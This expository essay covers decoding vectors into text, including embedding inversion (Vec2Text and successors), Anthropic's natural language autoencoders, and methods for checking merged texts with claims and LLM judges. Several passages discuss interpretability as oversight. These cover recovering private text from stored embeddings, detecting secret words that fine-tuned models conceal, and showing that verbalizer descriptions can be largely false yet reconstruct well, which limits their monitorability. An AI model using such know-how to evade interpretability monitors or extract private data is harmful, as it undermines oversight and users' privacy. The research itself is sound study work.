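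Morris and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy, because companies often store embeddings in databases, assuming nobody can read them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on newer commercial embeddings and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47 percent of health instructions and 25 percent of general instructions, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. With Mistral's embeddings, it recovered 32 and 19 percent. These rates are lower than the 92 percent above, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess at a time. The health instructions may have been easier to recover because many are worded similarly, such as those asking for the symptoms of a disease.

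Vec2Text needs a new corrector for every encoder, and each took Elaasar and Lopes between 28 and 48 hours to train on five graphics processors. Later methods avoid much of this training. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) trains a corrector once, on the outputs of a different encoder, and reuses it for encoders that didn't exist at the time. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other methods. ALGEN learns a matrix that converts embeddings from one encoder into those of another, for which a decoder already exists. Zero2Text needs no training in advance. A language model generates candidate sentences, and Zero2Text adjusts the same kind of matrix as it compares their embeddings with the target embedding.

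A prompt can sometimes be recovered exactly from a model's activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports recovering every token of 20-token prompts from the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small. But this method recovers only the prompt, not what the model was computing from it.

### Decoding vectors that no text produced

The result of king − man + woman poses a different problem, because there is no original text to recover. A decoder trained on embeddings of real texts may also handle it badly. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise hardly affected search but reduced the accuracy of Vec2Text to 13 percent of its original level, as measured by overlapping phrases. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) explains that embeddings of real texts lie on a limited surface within the space, and noise moves them off it. If the program adds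 noise to both the target and the guess, the corrector sees

(e − ê) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two noise vectors. It may then change the wording to account for noise. Adding or subtracting embeddings can also produce a vector that lies away from those of real texts, and a corrector may treat the gap as missing meaning.

One solution is to train the decoder and the operations together, as InterSent does. Another is to train an autoencoder (a paired encoder and decoder) whose vectors fill the space more evenly, so a vector between two texts is more likely to decode into a sensible sentence. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, using an adapted GPT-2 as the decoder. They trained a small classifier on the vectors for each quality they wanted to control, such as positive sentiment or past tense. To edit a sentence,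 their program moves the sentence's vector in a direction that improves the weighted sum of the classifiers' scores, then decodes the result.

Liu and colleagues generated new sentences with a chosen sentiment, tense and level of formality. The sentences had the right sentiment 97 percent of the time, the right tense 92 percent and the right formality 93 percent, which matched or beat a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for each combination. But the sentences were less fluent than GPT-2's, with a perplexity of 25.8 compared with 10.3 (lower is better).

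A language model may be able to decode a mixture of text embeddings without a special decoder. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages the embeddings of two examples, inserts the result into a prompt and instructs the model to copy its input.

### Predicting the next sentence as a vector

Meta's Large Concept Model, from 2024, uses a decoder to write whole documents. *The Future of AI* (2025) describes the model's three parts. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a core network predicts the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turns that prediction into text or speech. The core doesn't work with words, so the decoder can turn the same predicted vector into a sentence in English or another language.

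The encoder and decoder come from *SONAR* (2023), a sentence embedding system. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), SONAR covers 200 languages and represents each sentence as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its decoder learned to translate sentences and to reproduce them, and another part of the training moved the vectors of a sentence and its translations closer together.

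Predicting a vector is difficult because a text can continue in many ways. After "The kitten heard a noise", the next sentence may be "It ran away" or "It went back to sleep". Suppose these are equally likely and have the embeddings (5, 1) and (1, 5). A core that minimises the average squared distance to the right answer should predict their midpoint, (3, 3), which may decode into a sentence that nobody would write there.

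*SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps the sentence vectors but trains the model to raise the probability the decoder gives each token of the correct next sentence. The predicted vector then doesn't have to be the average of the two continuations, because it can lead the decoder to give some probability to each. The paper covers only English and claims greater efficiency on long texts but no fundamentally new abilities. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) is a successor to the SONAR embeddings for text and speech.

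These models are easier for a reader to follow because each step corresponds to a sentence. But if the core continues from its predicted vector instead of re-embedding the decoded sentence, later steps can use information that the sentence doesn't contain. The decoded text then describes the process but isn't the only channel between steps, whereas separate calls to a language model share only the text passed between them.

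### Natural language autoencoders

An activation inside an ordinary language model doesn't have to correspond to any sentence. It may contain the topic of a long document, the grammar of the current phrase and a plan for the next line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method behind Anthropic's verbalizer for such activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The method trains two networks, which both start as copies of the model whose activations are to be explained.

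The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the program replaces the token embedding with the activation vector, scaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes a description that is a few short paragraphs long.

The reconstructor receives only the description. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, plus a final linear step that turns its last activation into a prediction ĥ of the original activation h. Going from a vector to text and back to a vector in this way is a round trip. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score it by the fraction of variance explained:

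FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has a mean squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor has one of 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75.

The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what information a language model would need to predict the next words. For a passage that breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude's summary included the unfinished name, the historical subject and the formal style. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to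 predict the activation from the summary. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no summaries. For the models that Anthropic released, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate vectors. Errors can't be backpropagated from the reconstructor to the verbalizer, because choosing words interrupts the calculation between them. The reconstructor itself learns by backpropagation from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing too differently from how it did before this stage.

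The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. So the descriptions contain more of the information in an activation than the summaries did, but still leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

Vec2Text also converts vectors to text and back, but its encoder is fixed. Here the reconstructor learns along with the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE increased. With the warm start, paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions also contain false details.

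### Analogies put into words

Verbalizers learn from single activations, so they may not be able to describe a sum. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested this with word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used the verbalizers Anthropic released for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

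They took 573 word pairs from the Google analogy dataset, recorded each word's activation, and calculated vectors such as

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

Combining every two word pairs from the same category, excluding combinations that repeated a word, gave 30,176 vectors. About 60 percent of these involve cities and their countries or states, so the averages mostly reflect geography. The verbalizer generated four descriptions of each vector, and a description counted as naming a word if it contained that word anywhere.

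The table gives the results for activations recorded at the words themselves. The "target" is the word that completes the analogy, here "queen", and the "third word" is "woman". The last two columns are controls.

| Model | Names the third word | Names the target | Names the target, if it names neither added word | Names the target, if the third word alone never evokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 80% | 91% | 79% |
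| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 87% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 84% | 94% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 81% | 95% | 82% |

The other added word, "king", appeared in 27 to 34 percent of descriptions, and the subtracted word, "man", almost never did.

The first control tests whether the verbalizer names the target because it has already written an input word. For example, it might write "woman" and then "queen" because the words are related. If so, descriptions without the added words should name the target less often, but they named it more often, in 91 to 95 percent of cases.

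For some analogies, the third word alone might be enough to produce the target, since a description of "Baghdad" may well mention Iraq without any arithmetic. In the second control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues verbalized the third word's activation by itself and kept only the analogies for which none of these descriptions named the target. Among those, 77 to 82 percent of the combined vector's descriptions still named it.

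Both controls gave weaker results for activations recorded after the word. At the token that opens the model's reply, 74 percent of all Gemma 3 12B descriptions named the target, but only 40 percent did after the second control removed the easier analogies. Only Llama 3.3's results stayed strong at all the informative positions.

The controls don't show how much the subtraction contributes. In Greece − Athens + Baghdad, the sum of "Greece" and "Baghdad" already suggests a country and the capital of Iraq. The verbalizer is a language model that knows geography, so it might infer "Iraq" from this mixture even if the vector for "Iraq" is not especially close to it. The first control can't rule this out, because the verbalizer could make the inference without writing "Baghdad" first. Verbalizing h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) would help test how much the subtraction matters. It would also show how often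 descriptions mention Athens without the subtraction. If they rarely do, its absence from the published descriptions is only weak evidence that the subtraction removed it.

Even so, the descriptions are informative because they can name the input words, which the usual analogy rule excludes. A reader who sees only the rule's answer, "queen", can't tell whether the vector is still mostly "king" or "woman". For the two largest models, the verbalizer's descriptions named the third word nearly as often as the target, which suggests that the sum retains much of that input. The verbalizer also treated added and subtracted words quite differently, a difference the rule hides by excluding both.

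Naming the target in a description is also easier than ranking it first, because a description contains many words and the target counts wherever it appears. Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't run a nearest-word search on the same vectors, so their percentages don't show that a verbalizer solves more analogies than the older method.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also applied subtraction to pairs of models. One of them, Federico Torrielli, had released 20 versions of each model, each trained to conceal a different secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf". The researchers gave a changed model and the original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and verbalized the difference. For most versions, some descriptions named the secret word, often at tokens that came before the user's prompt. But the verbalizers also tended to mention "book" and "song" for versions with other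 secrets, so a word in a single description could mislead an investigator. On secret words left out of the training, further training on such differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9 to 36 percent for Qwen, but only from 6 to 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

### Turning edited descriptions into vectors

The reconstructor makes it possible to work in the other direction. A person can edit a description and turn the edit into a vector. Let z be the original description and z′ the edited one. The program calculates

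Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

where AR is the reconstructor, and adds Δ to the model's activation after scaling it to a chosen strength. This is much like an analogy offset, except that each side is the vector for a whole description and not for a word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit many times. The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the resulting vector at the line break.

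When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But it succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. Subtraction may help because it cancels errors that the reconstructor makes on both descriptions.

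The experiment shows that information at the line break affects the rhyme and that an edit in English can change the rhyme. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model replaced one plan with another, because the edited description contains the word "mouse" many times and the vector may simply make that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the code, but almost always gives an even one with it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, then added the average of the resulting vectors at that position. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector, even though the edit contained no instruction to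 choose an odd number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. A simpler possibility is that the vector only weakened the information about the reward. This would have the same effect as turning the reward into a penalty, because the model gives odd numbers when there is no reward. Asking for any whole number could help separate these explanations, since a penalty for even numbers should make the model choose odd ones more often than it would with no information about rewards. The original effect is also fragile, as it changes with the size of the reward and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

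Neither intervention tests the whole description. The edit leaves most of its sentences unchanged, so their contributions to Δ largely cancel, whether the sentences are true or false.

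## Checking a result by reading it

A description of an activation is hard to check because nobody can read the activation itself. When a text operation merges two reports, people can read both the sources and the result. Suppose a language model merges these two invented reports of one drug trial:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Report A | A twelve-week trial compared a new blood-pressure drug with a placebo in 600 adults. Average blood pressure fell further in the group that took the drug. Nobody left the trial because of side effects. |
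| Report B | The trial of the new drug ran at four hospitals. In patients over 70, the drug worked no better than the placebo. |
| Merger | In a twelve-week trial at four hospitals, 600 adults took either a new blood-pressure drug or a placebo. Average blood pressure fell further in the group that took the drug, and nobody left the trial because of side effects. |

The merged text reads well, and everything in it is true if the reports are, but it leaves out the patients over 70. A doctor who reads only the merged text might prescribe the drug to a 75-year-old.

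Language models often make mistakes of this kind. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, all from early 2025 or before, with the original scientific texts. Even when told to be accurate, most models stated the results more broadly than the originals did. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

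### Entailment in both directions

As with the sentences about Emma's walk, we can treat each text as a set of claims. A correct merger should contain the same claims as the two reports together, so entailment should hold in both directions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the reports together entail the merger? | Yes |
| Does the merger entail report A? | Yes |
| Does the merger entail report B? | No |

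Checking only for made-up content, by testing whether the reports entail the merger, misses the error. Checking for contradictions also misses it. The merger is compatible with report B because the average can improve even if the drug does nothing for one group. Only testing whether the merger entails report B reveals that something is missing, and that test doesn't identify what.

If the merger had included the claim that the drug beat the placebo "in adults of all ages", report B would contradict that claim, and the test for made-up content would also catch the error. The omission is harder to detect because the false conclusion a reader is likely to draw does not appear in the merger.

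### Checking single claims

Splitting the texts into single claims helps to locate the error. FActScore, which Min and others introduced in 2023, does this for text written by language models. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method extracts "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a source. The score is the precision:

precision = supported claims in the output / all claims in the output

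The reports support all six claims in the merger, so its precision is 1. To find omissions, we have to start from the claims in the sources and calculate the recall:

recall = source claims found in the output / all source claims

| Claim in the reports | In the merger? |
|---|---|
| The trial compared a new blood-pressure drug with a placebo | Yes |
| 600 adults took part | Yes |
| The trial lasted twelve weeks | Yes |
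| Average blood pressure fell further with the drug | Yes |
| Nobody left because of side effects | Yes |
| The trial ran at four hospitals | Yes |
| In patients over 70, the drug worked no better than the placebo | No |

The recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and the table shows which claim is missing. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that early methods neglected recall and proposes measuring the share of relevant source facts that an output includes.

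The recall would also have been 0.86 if the merger had kept the exception and left out the number of hospitals. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore gives more weight to important facts. But importance is hard to judge consistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade how serious it would be to omit various details from medical notes. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With a written grading guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66.

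The way a program splits the text also affects the verdict. Suppose a better merger contains the sentence "The drug worked, but not in patients over 70." A program might split this into "The drug worked" and "The drug did not work in patients over 70". The first claim leaves out the exception, so a checker might reject it even though the full sentence is correct. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a common rule that counts a sentence as contradictory if any of its claims is. Under this rule, rejecting the first claim means rejecting the whole sentence.

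Later methods try to produce better claims. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE rewrites claims with vague references, which would turn "It failed in this group" into a claim about the drug and patients over 70. SAFE also removes claims it classifies as irrelevant, but critics found that this discards many claims worth checking. VeriScore is instead designed to extract only verifiable claims. The best size for a claim may depend on the program that checks it, as it did in 2025 work that *CREDENCE* (2026) cites. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to the quality of the claims.

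### Laws that an operation should obey

We can also test an operation without deciding what the right answer is, by checking whether it obeys laws. For example, adding a text and then subtracting it should restore the original. If A and B share no content, then

(A ∪ B) − B = A

Both reports mention the trial and the drug, but we can ignore that overlap here. Subtracting report B from the flawed merger removes the four hospitals and leaves everything in report A, so the merger satisfies the law even though the exception is missing. Subtracting report A should restore report B, but it leaves only "The trial ran at four hospitals", which exposes the error. It's important to subtract each input in turn, because a program that ignored report B and returned report A as the merger would also satisfy the law as written above.

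Another law is that the order of the reports shouldn't affect what the merged report means. Testing this catches a model that gives more weight to whichever report comes first, but not one that drops the exception in both orders.

The most direct test is to change one claim in the input. For example, we can delete the sentence about patients over 70 from report B and merge the reports again. If the new merger means the same as the old one, the operation did not use that sentence. This test doesn't require anyone to write a correct merger, but someone has to check that the deletion worked. Fox and colleagues similarly tried to remove single facts from medical notes to test automated checkers. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

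A broken law doesn't show which operation caused the problem. If a language model also does the subtraction, it may have dropped the exception at that stage.

### The likely cosine similarity

Suppose that a text's embedding is the sum of one vector for each claim, and that these vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the flawed merger, with six claims, and a complete merger with seven would be

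6 / √(6 × 7) = 0.93

Claims about the same trial are more alike than this. If each pair of claim vectors has a cosine of 0.5, the score rises to 24 / √(21 × 28), or 0.99. Under these assumptions, the score is the same whichever claim is missing. Real embeddings aren't exact sums, but the calculation shows why a missing claim may hardly affect the score.

A correct merger in different words could easily score lower. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model, with 80 million parameters, on 8,327 texts. Each text came with a near-copy, in which one fact was altered, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. The average cosine with the original was 0.99 for the near-copy and 0.83 for the faithful rewrite, and the near-copy scored higher in 99.58 percent of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap. Even among the quarter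 of rewrites that had grown least, the near-copies scored an average of 0.12 higher.

Training the model on such examples raised its preference for the faithful rewrite from 0.4 to 29 percent. It also made the model worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its cosines and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the training taught it to penalise all omissions, including the many that a good summary makes.

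Some software relies on cosines to decide whether a text has kept its meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a program that was supposed to raise an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite was below 0.60. The program caught none of 56 changes in meaning, because all of them had cosines above 0.83. In one, "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug", with a cosine of 0.96.

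Embeddings may still contain information about such reversals. Cosines mostly reflect shared words, and reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes many. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding setups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90 percent of the time. The test used only ten pairs of each kind.

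### What a reader gains over a score

A reader who compares the merger with the reports can point to the missing sentence. Someone else can then dispute the objection, perhaps by arguing that "average" already implies that the drug may not work for everyone. They would find nothing specific to dispute in a cosine of 0.99, and only a little more in an overall rating from 0 to 4, like the one people gave the set-like operations on sentences. A heart specialist can also judge how much the exception matters without knowing anything about the model.

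Fox and colleagues had a physician read and judge ten medical notes on which two automated checkers had reached opposite conclusions. The physician didn't know which checker had reached which conclusion, and agreed with the claim-by-claim checker every time. This evidence is limited because there were only ten notes and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

However, people also miss things. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, researchers planted errors in messages to patients that a language model had drafted. Physicians who reviewed the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. Someone who reads the merged report but never opens report B cannot notice the omission.

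### Entailment models and language-model judges

Checking every claim by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use an entailment model or a language model as a judge. Entailment models can be less accurate on texts from a new source. When Frias used one instead of the cosine, it ranked a faithful instruction above an altered one 83 percent of the time on one set of texts, but only 53 percent on a set written separately. The second set had just 40 texts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 71 percent. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous examples in datasets for testing fact-checkers, so some of a model's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

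Language-model judges have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation along with a note about it. The researchers made each flawed note by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight versions of an ordinary judge rated the flawed note below its unaltered version 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact had been removed, where guessing would score 50 percent.

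In practice, a judge sees one note and has no twin to compare it with. The table shows how the best ordinary judge did at this task, along with two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note:

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, checked in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
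| List of facts, checked in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing to look up. For the drug trial, a judge can answer "Does the merger state that the drug failed in patients over 70?" more easily than "Is the merger complete?" *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a simpler test, where models had trouble identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened text.

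The comparison is somewhat biased towards the methods with lists. Fox and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the results, and the single-call method, unlike the ordinary judge, could reason at length before answering. Even so, both methods missed most of the omissions.

On other tasks, judges sometimes agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge had to decide whether AI responses broke given rules. Its kappa with human raters was 0.71, compared with 0.76 among the raters. Judges did less well in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which concerns suggestions for improving software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 43 percent of the cases it should have rejected. Adding a sentence telling it to be conservative raised its kappa with people from 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5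 reached 0.59, still below the 0.72 among human experts.

High overall agreement can also hide a bias. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had LLM judges score whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Across all pairs, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92. When the prompt revealed the supposed answer, the correlation was 0.78 to 0.87 among pairs that didn't match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among those that did. The judges may have been repeating the answer in the prompt. Another possible explanation is that the scores for matching pairs barely varied, which often makes a correlation low. Human raters gave those pairs an average of 9.8 points, against 1.9 for the others.

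A judge's answer also depends on the form of the question. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), language models rated the similarity of two medical reports out of 10. Llama 3.1 still gave 8 or more when "back muscle spasm" had become "no back muscle spasm". A single similarity score therefore has much of the same problem as a cosine, which can be avoided by asking the judge about a specific claim.

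### When careful readers disagree

FActScore assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether a source supports a claim. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested a similar assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They asked people to rate on a slider how likely one sentence is to be true, given another. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

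If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, as they did for most pairs. But for 20 percent of pairs, a second cluster contained more than a fifth of the ratings, and the clusters usually predicted ratings that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had set aside. One such disagreement was over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

People disagreed more when they had more context. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph before judging a sentence. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which may explain some of the increase, but they also give readers more opportunity to draw on their own background knowledge. Disagreements about operations on paragraphs may therefore be more common than tests on single sentences suggest.

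Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the probabilities from an entailment model of the time did not match the spread of human ratings. A 60 percent probability of entailment from a model like this doesn't mean that 60 percent of readers would accept the claim.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski explain that instead of the strict definition, language researchers generally use a looser one, in which A entails B if a typical reader of A would conclude that B is most likely true. Under the strict definition, the merger of the drug trial reports is compatible with report B. But a typical reader of the merger would probably conclude that the drug works in older patients too, which contradicts report B. Two careful people could therefore reach different verdicts on the merger because they are using different definitions.

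*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examines 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. In one pair, the premise was "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis was that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 people, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Strictly, the answer is neutral, but "can be" may suggest that some offices aren't helpful. Earlier researchers had selected the 3,113 pairs because people disagreed about them, so this sample doesn't show how common disagreement is in general.

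Choi also tested whether words like "not", "every" and "most" explain the disagreement, since these words complicate natural logic. They accounted for only a few percent of the variation between pairs. People seem to disagree mostly for other reasons, such as what a phrase implies or what they already know about the subject.

To separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four people label 500 of these pairs and write a reason for every label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the reasons without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reasons for it.

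By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. For example, one person chose entailment for two sentences about Jesuits in Asia but gave a reason about a speaker who doesn't understand something. Nobody accepted that reason, including the person who wrote it. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the errors, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes that people recognised themselves. Agreement between the four people, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that most of the other annotators had accepted, partly because removing unpopular labels automatically increases agreement.

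The definition isn't perfect, because it can count a label as an error even if other people still find it reasonable. One premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One person labelled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the reason for it made sense.

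The same method can help with the drug trial. Suppose a different merger contains the sentence "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults", and two readers disagree about whether the reports support it. One reads it as a claim about the average adult, which report A supports. The other takes it to include patients over 70, which report B does not support. Both have read the reports correctly, so rereading them won't settle the disagreement. The sentence is ambiguous, and adding "on average, though not in patients over 70" will fix it. If a reader instead claims that the reports show a benefit in patients over 70, that is an error, and the second sentence of report B should be enough to correct it.

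## What is lost when a vector is put into words

Verbalizers describe activations in English so that people can read them, but English may be unable to express everything a vector represents. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler argued that natural language is a poor medium for machines in general. He proposed that machines accumulate knowledge by reading and writing, as people do, but in quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which are graphs whose nodes are embeddings.

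### Graphs of embeddings instead of sentences

Drexler's argument compares QNRs with language on three points:

1. Words are coarse. An embedding can stand for any word, but also for meanings that fall between words, or for an image that no phrase fully describes.
2. Syntax is limited. A graph can represent the structure of any sentence, but also patterns of connection that no sentence has.
3. Text doesn't suit gradient training. Neural networks learn through many tiny changes, and there is no tiny change from "dog" to "wolf". Training can move an embedding by any amount.

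He concludes that QNRs can express everything language can and more. In the sentence "The dog bit the man, and he shouted at it", a reader has to work out what "it" refers to. In a graph, both events can link to the same node for the dog. The graphs in *Sentence Smith* can do this too, but their nodes are fixed labels such as "bite-01". In a QNR, the dog's node would be a vector that could also encode how large, old and angry the dog was.

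Drexler expects QNRs to be easier to interpret than ordinary language models, which spread their knowledge over billions of parameters. In a QNR, a node or a small group of nodes could have its own meaning, so someone could inspect the part that represents the dog separately from the part that represents the bite. He also suggests training networks to translate between English and QNRs, which would give people a readable version.

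The conclusion about expressive power follows if a QNR can represent any sentence. But if a node encodes something that no phrase describes, nobody can fully translate it into words, so the extra expressive power is in the part that people can't read.

The meanings of the nodes may also drift. Suppose a node starts with the embedding of "safe". Each training step moves it in whatever direction reduces the system's errors, with no requirement that it continue to match how people use the word. Eventually it might mean "passes the tests used in training", while "safe" is still the nearest English word. Drexler counts ease of adjustment as an advantage, but it also makes this drift possible. Translating the graph back into English would reveal the change only if the translation were accurate, and a successful round trip doesn't guarantee accuracy.

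### From a good round trip to a true description

Anthropic's verbalizers raise the same problem, because their training rewards only a successful round trip. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The reconstructor receives nothing but the description.
2. It produces a vector close to the original activation.
3. So the description contains information about the activation.
4. So the description is true of the activation.

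The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third, because false statements can also carry information. If a man always confuses left and right, anyone who knows this can find the station from his directions. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can learn to compensate for the verbalizer's errors in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how a claim's truth affects reconstruction. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims about the input text and check each claim, then deleted the claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the change in error is only weak evidence of whether any single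 claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret this result differently and argue that true claims help most because they are usually the closest to the topic. They reason that if the score measured truth, a false claim wouldn't help more when it is on the right topic. But one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention, and this false claim helps the reconstructor far more than a false claim about baseball would.

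The deletion test can't fully separate the two interpretations. A false claim about a Korean source also implies the true claim that the passage concerns Korea, and the reconstructor may be using only the true claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. This is clearer evidence that accurate claims did not improve the score enough to make the descriptions more accurate. In the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about general themes were accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations.

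*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the inference more directly by training two verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries used for the warm start. One set was as plausible as Claude could make it, and the other was deliberately false. A language model then judged what share of the claims in each verbalizer's descriptions was plausible.

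| Summaries in the warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two verbalizers had almost the same final score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of a passage correctly, which may have supplied much of the information for the reconstruction. Both verbalizers were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. But they show that descriptions can be almost entirely false and still have a high FVE.

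### Claims about what a model is doing

All of these tests concern claims about the text the model was reading, which people can check for themselves. Verbalizers also produce claims about what the model is planning or believes. Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterizes what it does. In their example, a description includes the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

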